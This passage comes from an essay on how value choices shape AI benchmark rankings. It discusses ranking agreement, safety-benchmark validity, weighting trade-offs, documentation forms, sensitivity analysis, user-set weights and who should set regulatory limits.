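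However, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, found that the ranking doesn't always hold when the purpose changes. They tested programs with ImageNet accuracies from 57 to 83 per cent on six practical datasets, including satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. On several of these, programs with higher ImageNet accuracy didn't consistently do better.

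Hardt accepts that rankings of language models are less dependable, and one reason is that some systems have had more preparation for a test than others. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how much this matters. They ranked 61 fairly small downloadable systems on each of 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they agree on only half of all pairs of systems. For the systems as released by their developers, tau averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks typically put about 76 per cent of pairs in the same order. When they gave every system the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it, average tau rose to 0.76, or about 88 per cent of pairs, and the first principal component's share of the variation rose from 70 to 86 per cent. *Test-time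 RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar improvement for two mathematics benchmarks, using a method that needs no training data.

These results support the sceptic, because much of the disagreement between benchmarks apparently came from unequal preparation. But whether preparation should count depends on the user's purpose. A hospital that will train a system on its own records should want to know which system does best after training. A patient will use a system as it comes, so what it has already learned matters to her. On the averages above, two benchmarks disagree on 24 per cent of pairs when systems are compared as they come and on 12 per cent after training, so the choice of tasks matters about twice as much to the patient.

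### Adding tests of safety

Most of this evidence comes from tests of ability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 systems on 56 benchmarks. Of these, 17 were meant to test abilities such as reasoning, and 39 were meant to test aspects of safety such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests. They left out four benchmarks on which the systems hardly differed and four with formatting problems. For the other 48, they checked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank systems alike, and whether those meant to measure different things rank them less alike.

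The ability benchmarks passed the first check but mostly failed the second. Tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as with one another, so ranking systems by reasoning or by knowledge may give much the same order. Many safety benchmarks failed even the first check, because correlations between two tests of refusal, or between two tests of bias, were often close to zero or negative. A builder who picks one bias test instead of another can therefore get a very different ranking. The pattern was similar for systems released before and after October 2024.

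"Bias" may cover several qualities that needn't go together, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety tests are bad. If the word does cover several qualities, choosing which one to test is a value judgment that changes the ranking. But some of the disagreement comes from the scoring format. Two benchmarks agreed more if they shared a format, such as multiple choice, than if they were supposed to measure the same concept. In a statistical model that included both, the effect of a shared format was twice that of a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). Nobody's values require a bias ranking to depend on the answer format, so this part of the disagreement looks like a defect.

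Some tests may also measure something other than what their names suggest. BBQ, a popular test of social bias, has questions like one that describes Maria and John often going to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell. A system that picks John may be biased, or it may reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

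*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, reaches the same conclusion by a different method. Ai2 collected the answers of 100 downloadable systems to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It then fitted a statistical model with several hidden qualities, without specifying which benchmark was meant to test what. Two main qualities emerged, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. The table gives the strength of each benchmark's correlation with them, ignoring its direction:

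| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | 0.89 | 0.21 |

Systems that reason better scored higher on BBQ but lower on WMDP, which rewards systems for not giving dangerous facts about subjects such as biology. The choice of which benchmark to add to a safety index therefore affects whether the index rewards or penalises good reasoning. What people want "safe" to mean partly determines whether a system is safer when it lacks dangerous knowledge, or only when it refuses to share it.

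Ai2's result also exposes a weakness in the sceptic's argument. Finding a general factor in one set of tests can't show that the choice of tests makes no difference, since another set might not have produced it. A single number would summarise the six reasoning benchmarks fairly well, but it couldn't also summarise the refusal tests. Ai2 warns that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different qualities, and all of its systems date from March 2025 or earlier.

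Researchers still disagree about how much safety tests overlap. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues studied 192 systems and eight safety benchmarks, and they write that such benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate heavily. The choice of benchmarks may explain part of the conflict with Desai and colleagues. In Ai2's data, six tests built around harmful requests all correlated at 0.84 or more with the same quality. But Desai and colleagues found weak agreement even among tests of refusal. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution that data from AI benchmarks often differ from the human test results for which statisticians designed item response theory.

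### Variety and stability

A builder might try to satisfy everyone by including many different tasks in a benchmark. In 2021, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues described a "benchmark lottery", in which a method can look best because of the tasks that researchers happened to choose. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) found that more varied tasks make a benchmark less stable, even though variety might seem to make the lottery fairer.

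Zhang and Hardt treat a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the AI systems are candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores from each task, while others combine the rankings. For the second kind, Zhang and Hardt apply a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which implies that any reasonable way of combining rankings will sometimes let a third system affect the order of two others.

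Suppose system A beats system B on three tasks and loses on two. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A comes first. Then a weaker system, C, is added, which loses to B on all five tasks but beats A on the two that A lost to B. A's average rank becomes 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6, so B comes first, although neither A nor B has changed. This couldn't have happened if A had beaten B on all five tasks.

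Zhang and Hardt examined seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more a benchmark's tasks differed in how they ranked systems, the more easily irrelevant changes altered its overall ranking. Such changes include adding weak systems or adjusting a metric in a way that shouldn't matter.

A reversal caused by system C doesn't reflect anyone's values, so an unstable ranking isn't in itself evidence that value choices matter. But the trade-off is also a problem for the sceptic. A ranking is most stable when its tasks rank systems similarly, and then most of the tasks add little. If builders choose tasks to capture different things people care about, the tasks are more likely to rank systems differently, and their weights will then matter more.

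### Which decisions depend on the choice?

The sceptic is mostly right that value choices don't change a rough ranking by ability. A government that wants to know whether downloadable systems are catching up with the best ones will probably get a similar answer from any broad set of tests in English. But value choices have changed the order of close competitors. In the test of factual questions described earlier, Claude 4.1 Opus overtook GPT-5 and Grok 4 once the scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer. The choice of subject can also matter. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that rankings on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, vary substantially between subjects.

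Tests that agree perfectly about the order of systems can still disagree about which ones pass an absolute limit. With a pass mark of 80 per cent, a program that scored 88 on the old ImageNet photographs and 76 on the new ones would pass only the first test, even if its rank stayed the same. A general index has a similar problem. Epoch AI calls absolute values on its index meaningless by themselves, and a system's value can shift slightly when results for other systems are added. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that the distances between points on such a scale depend on modelling assumptions. A law that restricted every system above 160 points would therefore depend on those assumptions too. Even if tests correlated perfectly, people would still have to weigh the harm of each kind of error to choose 160 instead of 155.

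Value choices make the clearest difference when people weigh safety against usefulness. Desai and colleagues found a strong inverse relation between tests of refusing harmful requests and tests of answering harmless ones, so systems that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. With scores like these, each of three systems can come first:

| | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
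| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 90% | 80% |
| Harmless requests answered | 70% | 85% | 92% |
| Average with 80% of the weight on refusing | 92.4 | 89.0 | 82.4 |
| Average with equal weights | 84.0 | 87.5 | 86.0 |
| Average with 80% of the weight on answering | 75.6 | 86.0 | 89.6 |

There is little evidence either way for speakers of minority languages. Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks that didn't use English or Latin characters, and most of the tests behind the general factor are in English. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) compares rankings for particular languages and kinds of task with rankings for random groups of comparisons. The rankings by language and task predicted the winner between two systems much more decisively, which suggests that a global ranking hides real differences between users. But the languages include Turkish and Portuguese, which have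 tens of millions of speakers or more, so the result may not apply to minority languages.

A global ranking could easily hide a small group's preference. If speakers of one language cast 2 per cent of the votes, and 30 per cent of them prefer system A to system B while 60 per cent of all other voters do, A still wins 59.4 per cent of the total. Speakers of that language would be better off with B. Researchers would need several good tests in each language to find out whether this happens in practice, and the languages with the fewest digital resources still lack them.

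## How can value choices in evaluation be made openly?

Someone who accepts that values shape evaluations still needs to tell acceptable influences from unacceptable ones. A hospital that deducts extra marks for missed heart attacks lets its concern for patients affect the ranking. It would be unacceptable for the hospital to deduct extra marks for whatever its favourite supplier's rival got wrong, even though that would also be a case of its preferences affecting the ranking. Openness helps because outsiders can't object to a choice they don't know about, but it doesn't make a bad choice acceptable.

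### Which influences are acceptable?

*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* sorts the possible answers into five groups, following a scheme that Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt devised for science in general. The groups differ in what decides whether a value may influence machine learning. Applied to the hospital's benchmark, they come out roughly like this:

| What decides | What the hospital could do | Where this fails |
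|---|---|---|
| The value itself | Weight errors out of concern for patients, but not for a supplier's profit | People disagree about which values are good and how to rank them |
| The consequences | Use any weights that lead it to a system that performs well | Someone has to decide what performing well means |
| The role the value plays | Let concern for patients set the pass mark, but not alter the count of errors | A selfish value can play a permitted role |
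| Other people's expectations | Follow the published standards that readers rely on | The standards may be bad |
| The institution | Make any choice that survives criticism from people with different interests | Few hospitals have such critics |

Most proposals in machine learning belong to the first two groups. People either call for particular values, such as fairness, or accept any value that doesn't reduce performance. The paper rejects the performance view because a system can score well and still suit its users badly. One of its examples is a program that scores job applicants by the tone of their CVs. "I am a highly motivated individual" counts as positive, while a plain statement of interest in a software job counts as neutral. The program could classify tone perfectly and still disadvantage applicants from less boastful cultures.

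The paper then proposes a test for the rules themselves, which it calls *contextual adequacy*. A good rule must lead to systems that are adequate for their purpose, in Parker's sense, so anyone who recommends a rule has to state the purpose and explain how people could tell whether a system achieves it. A rule that requires equal outcomes for every group fails this test in medicine, for example, because some diseases are more common in some groups.

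This demand is sensible, but the result depends on which purpose we assume. The paper favours Ben Green's approach to fairness, which tries to reduce the social inequalities behind the data and the harm that decisions do to disadvantaged people. That approach passes easily because the paper takes the purpose to be social justice. If a court only wanted to detain as many reoffenders as possible, another approach would do better. The paper allows us to reject some purposes, such as building sex chatbots that role-play violent and illegal acts, but it gives no rule for judging purposes that decent people disagree about.

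Another proposal is to let developers make value judgments as long as they disclose them, which they could do by stating their motives or the likely effects of their choices. Motives are informative when the choice is deliberate. For example, if developers define a good employee as one with high sales, they can explain that sales are easy to measure and teamwork isn't, and a critic can object.

Motives are much less informative when the harm is unexpected. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that selected American patients for extra care. Its developers used spending on a patient's healthcare as a proxy for need. Less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program tended to pass over Black patients. An honest note that spending data were plentiful would not have alerted anyone to this problem. A statement of the program's effects would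 have, but someone would first have had to look for them.

### What builders write down

Benchmark developers already have forms for disclosing their choices. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) provides 27 questions about who made an evaluation, what it tests, how it works and how reliable it is. They have to state whether the evaluation is meant to guide development, help people choose between systems, check that a system is ready for use, or advance research. These purposes can conflict, because someone developing a system wants quick, detailed feedback, while someone about to release one needs to know about rare but serious failures.

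Bordes and colleagues filled in the form for ImageNet as an example. They listed its purposes as research and choosing between systems, estimated that 5 per cent of the labels were wrong, and warned that the pictures lean towards Western settings. They also wrote that ImageNet doesn't suit medical images or assessments of fairness. A buyer could read all this in a minute, but a completed form can still be wrong or open to dispute. In this one, they included fine-grained recognition among the unsuitable uses, although the organisers had added 90 breeds of dog to test this.

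The questions that Bordes and colleagues describe don't cover the options that builders rejected. A reader who sees equal weights can't tell whether the builders considered any others. One sentence would often be enough, such as "We considered weighting illnesses by deaths, but the death records were incomplete." The checklist in *Measuring what Matters* comes closer to covering rejected options, because it includes the trade-offs in a benchmark's design. The paper recommends that builders publish the checklist as an appendix and explain every item they skip.

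Few builders provide this much. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined public records on 635 benchmarks and checked them against a list of 28 items, including goals, intended uses and known limitations. The median benchmark had 10.7 per cent of this information, or about three items. The records nearly always included scores but usually lacked the context needed to interpret them. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because only 211 of the benchmarks had a matching documentation card in the database, and some builders may have published details that the software didn't collect.

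*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026), a smaller audit done by hand, examined the documentation of 11 text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images. It distinguishes the people whose material goes into a benchmark from the people whose needs the scores are supposed to reflect. All 16 sets of documents identified their sources in a way that others could check. All 16 also mentioned intended users or settings, but none did so in a way that could be checked. Only nine gave any information about the people who labelled the data.

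Such gaps can affect scores. Nayeem and Rafiei took correct answers to questions from DROP, a reading test, and changed the spelling, date format or time format. The official exact-match score fell from 100 to 33.3 per cent. The sample was small, so the true drop could be from about 36 to 92 percentage points, but readers who use British spelling still have reason to want the scoring rule documented.

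Forms also encourage developers to use standard wording. *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (2025) cites a finding that only 14 per cent of model cards, the documents that describe AI systems, mentioned risks, and that 96 per cent of those mentions were identical. If 100 developers copied the same paragraph, an audit would record 100 disclosures, but readers would learn almost nothing about any of the systems.

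Peer reviewers could push for better answers. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li suggest that conferences give reviewers guidelines on the ethical risks of benchmark design and publish lists of papers that handle those risks well. They admit that nobody knows how such reviews affect researchers' behaviour, or how to make the reviews legitimate. They also doubt that individual builders can do much about path dependence.

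### Rerunning the evaluation

In a *sensitivity analysis*, evaluators repeat the work under other reasonable choices and report what changes. People who disagree about those choices can still accept a conclusion that stays the same under all of them. When a conclusion does change, they can see which choice to argue about.

AI judges are a good candidate for this treatment, because researchers usually set them up by intuition. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, varied the judge's instructions, its rating scale and the AI system that did the judging. On a task with right and wrong verdicts, the judges were correct 96.5 per cent of the time on average, and the design rarely affected their accuracy much. But leniency fell by 28.9 percentage points with more detailed instructions and by up to 56.1 points with a different judge. Two evaluators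 with accurate judges could therefore disagree about how many systems pass. How lenient a judge should be depends on which mistakes are worse, as with the fall detector.

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested its own ranking of eight systems. When the researchers redrew the sample of prompts 10,000 times, the bottom system stayed last in 99 per cent of the usable samples, but each of the middle four kept its place in only 27 to 48 per cent. That instability comes from chance, but changing the rule for choosing between overlapping test runs also changed the results of four of the eight systems. Both rules were defensible, and the researchers had originally applied one of them without recording it.

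The mix of questions in a test can also affect how systems compare. For *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), researchers repeatedly built tests of 1,000 questions under four sampling rules, one of which copied the mix of subjects on the voting site Chatbot Arena. Even when the overall ranking stayed broadly the same, the mix could reverse the order of two systems or change which one a buyer would select. *RankShift* (2026) cites a more worrying result from a study called SafetyRepro, in which a change of configuration alone could reverse which system counted as safer on every safety benchmark. It also cites research on software that works out how genes regulate one another, where the share of reversed comparisons ranged from none to 32.1 per cent, depending on which part of the method changed. Evaluators can only find out which choices matter by testing them.

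Sensitivity analysis can also expose weights that nobody stated. SWE-fficiency is a benchmark of 498 tasks in which AI systems make programs run faster. Its score is a *harmonic mean*, which weights each task by 1 divided by the system's result on it, so near-failures dominate. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) calculates that the ten worst tasks carry between 58.5 and 82.8 per cent of the total weight, depending on the system. For Claude Opus 4.5, one task with a result of 0.00134 carried 33.6 per cent. By these figures, leaving that task out would raise its score from about 0.22 to 0.34. Punishing near-failures is a reasonable choice, but someone who saw only the score would probably assume that the 498 tasks counted more evenly.

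Instead of ranking two systems, evaluators can often report the break-even point, the weighting at which both score the same. Suppose system A scores 90 on diagnosis and 70 on comforting patients, while system B scores 84 and 82. A has the higher average only if diagnosis gets more than two-thirds of the weight. If differences of less than 3 points could be chance, A is reliably ahead only when diagnosis gets more than five-sixths of the weight, and B is reliably ahead only when it gets less than half. A hospital unsure whether diagnosis deserves 60 or 65 per cent of the weight doesn't need to decide, because neither system is reliably ahead at either weight.

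*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) plots every possible set of weights for three categories of images on a triangle and colours each region by the winning system. One system wins when structured images get most of the weight. For many other weights, two of the leading systems don't differ meaningfully. The plot suits people who know that they care most about structured images but couldn't defend a weight of exactly 0.7.

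The weak point of all these methods is that somebody has to decide which alternatives are reasonable. A developer that likes a result could test only changes that make no difference, and one that dislikes it could add far-fetched changes until the result looked uncertain. Evaluators can guard against this by publishing their list of alternatives before they see any scores. Reuel and colleagues found no link to a plan registered in advance for any of the 635 benchmarks they examined, although an automated search could easily miss one.

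### Letting users set the weights

Builders can also publish detailed results and let each user weight them, much as Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, built a website that lets users do this with 135,634 votes on 53 AI systems from LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then called. They sorted the questions into 53 categories. Visitors can select categories, adjust their weights, read sample questions and see how the ranking changes.

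The weights affect which systems rank highest. Jung and colleagues compared each category's ranking with the overall ranking and found a correlation above 0.93 for applied engineering but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude systems was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. The overall ranking would have been a poor guide for a company that wanted help with spreadsheets.

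Jung and colleagues had ten people try the website in 45-minute interviews and report that it made the evaluation more transparent and better suited to particular needs. They recruited participants through a mailing list and required experience developing or evaluating AI models, so the study can't show whether a patient or a schoolteacher could use the controls.

User-set weights move some of the value judgment to the user, and the rest stays in the menu. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) makes this explicit. If *Rⱼ* is a system's error on criterion *j*, a user who chooses the weights *wⱼ* ranks systems by

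total error = Σ *wⱼ* × *Rⱼ*.

The builders decide which sets of weights users may request. If they allow only one set, the result is an ordinary leaderboard, however many criteria it has. Even if they allow every set, users can weight only the criteria that the builders chose to measure. Jung and colleagues had an AI system propose their broader categories and then revised the list by hand, adding about a tenth of the categories themselves. Other researchers might have given medical questions from parents a separate category.

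The selection of tests also affects people who keep the default weights. If there are three similar mathematics tests and one safety test, equal default weights give mathematics three-quarters of the total. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) proposes a formula that makes near-duplicates share their weight, so that adding another mathematics test would hardly change the balance. This is better than weighting every test equally, but the formula needs a measure of how similar two tests are, and an engineer might treat algebra and geometry as near-duplicates when a mathematics teacher wouldn't.

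Finally, an official who wants a particular supplier to win could adjust the weights until it does. A public body that buys AI systems should therefore fix and publish its weights before it sees the results.

### Asking the people affected

Users who set their own weights still depend on other people's questions and grades. Affected people could help write the questions and grade the answers, and LMArena is a large test of what happens when anyone may do both. Jung and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of the questions concerned programming and AI. More than 1,000 were only greetings, and voters picked a winner in 79 per cent of those cases, although the replies were often similar in quality.

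The voters were also imperfect judges of mathematics. Jung and colleagues selected problems with a definite answer and had two AI systems check the responses. When one response was right and the other wrong, voters preferred the right one only 74 per cent of the time. When both were right, voters still chose a winner in 56 per cent of cases, apparently because of style. People are the best authority on which explanation they find clearer, but not on whether its answer is correct. A benchmark could have patients judge whether medical advice is understandable and doctors judge whether it is accurate.

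Organisers can recruit participants more carefully. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The group was chosen to be roughly representative in age, gender, income and region. Anthropic then trained one system on the public's rules and another on its own. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the system trained on the public's rules showed less bias on BBQ. This result is encouraging, although BBQ may partly measure reasoning. However, the participants wrote rules for training rather than test questions, and people outside the United States had no say.

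Diekmann and Peterson recommend *value-sensitive design*, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues began to develop in the 1990s. Designers using it identify everyone a technology will affect and the values at stake, study what those people want and do, and work out how technical features support or hinder those values. They move back and forth between these tasks as the design develops. For a fall detector, they would consider relatives and call-centre staff as well as the wearer, and they might learn early that wearers take it off at night.

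The method is good at finding values that engineers would otherwise overlook, but less good at settling conflicts between those values. If a daughter wants a very sensitive alarm and her father wants to be left in peace, the designers still have to choose a threshold, even if they understand both perfectly. Involving participants can also make a decision look respectable when the organisers had already made it, so organisers should publish what people asked for and explain what they didn't adopt.

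### Who may set the limit?

Official guidance mostly concerns how people test and report. NIST staff's statistical advice is voluntary, as is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. For the systems with the most serious risks, the code calls for independent outside evaluators but allows exceptions, such as when a developer fails to find a qualified one. The Act itself requires developers to keep technical documents.

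*TechOps* (2025) provides templates for those documents, with sections on intended and unintended uses and on evaluation metrics. Developers can complete the model template without knowing every product that will use the model, and whoever builds a product fills in a separate document. This is practical because the same model might be used in a hospital and a video game. But the model's developer can't say how bad a missed heart attack is compared with a false alarm in a product that doesn't exist yet, so the product's builder has to decide that.

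Independent evaluators would add information that is now scarce. In Reuel and colleagues' data, 98.2 per cent of the pairings of a system with a benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 94 of 181 cases. Across 180 pairings that both the developer and an outsider had reported, developers disclosed on average none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and outsiders disclosed only 16.6 per cent of them.

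An evaluator's skill doesn't give it the authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. A company may set a stricter limit for itself, and a buyer may set one for risks that it alone will bear. A limit that protects outsiders should come from someone who answers to them, such as a legislature or a regulator acting under its instructions. Evaluators can tell the regulator how often a system fails and what effects each possible limit would have. Legislators who let developers set the limit also leave this value judgment to them. A legislature's authority is incomplete when an accident could hurt people in other countries, who can't vote for its members.

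Public decisions take time, and delay can do harm. Suppose a hospital's new system would prevent 10 deaths a month, and consulting patients first would take three months. During the consultation, 30 people would die whom the system would have saved. If the consultation has a one-in-ten chance of preventing a mistake that would kill 500 people, it saves 50 lives on average, so the hospital should wait. If the chance is one in twenty, it saves 25, so the hospital should introduce the system now and consult patients afterwards. A quick provisional decision with a fixed date for review is often a good compromise.

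Interested parties may also capture the process. Companies can afford to send experts to every meeting about a standard, while most of the patients it affects can't. A company could then press for tests that its own system passes, and the resulting standard would carry more authority than the company's own benchmark. It would help to pay representatives of patients to attend and to publish who proposed each requirement.

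Official numbers can also look more exact than they are. Only 16.0 per cent of the benchmark articles reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose a regulator bans systems that score above 80 per cent on a test of dangerous skills, and a new system gets 80.4 per cent of 1,000 questions right. The margin of error is about 2.5 points either way, so the score doesn't establish which side of the limit the system is on. Narrowing the margin to 0.4 points would take roughly 38,000 questions. It would be easier for the regulator to decide in advance whether a system within the margin counts as over the limit. That decision determines who bears the burden of proof.
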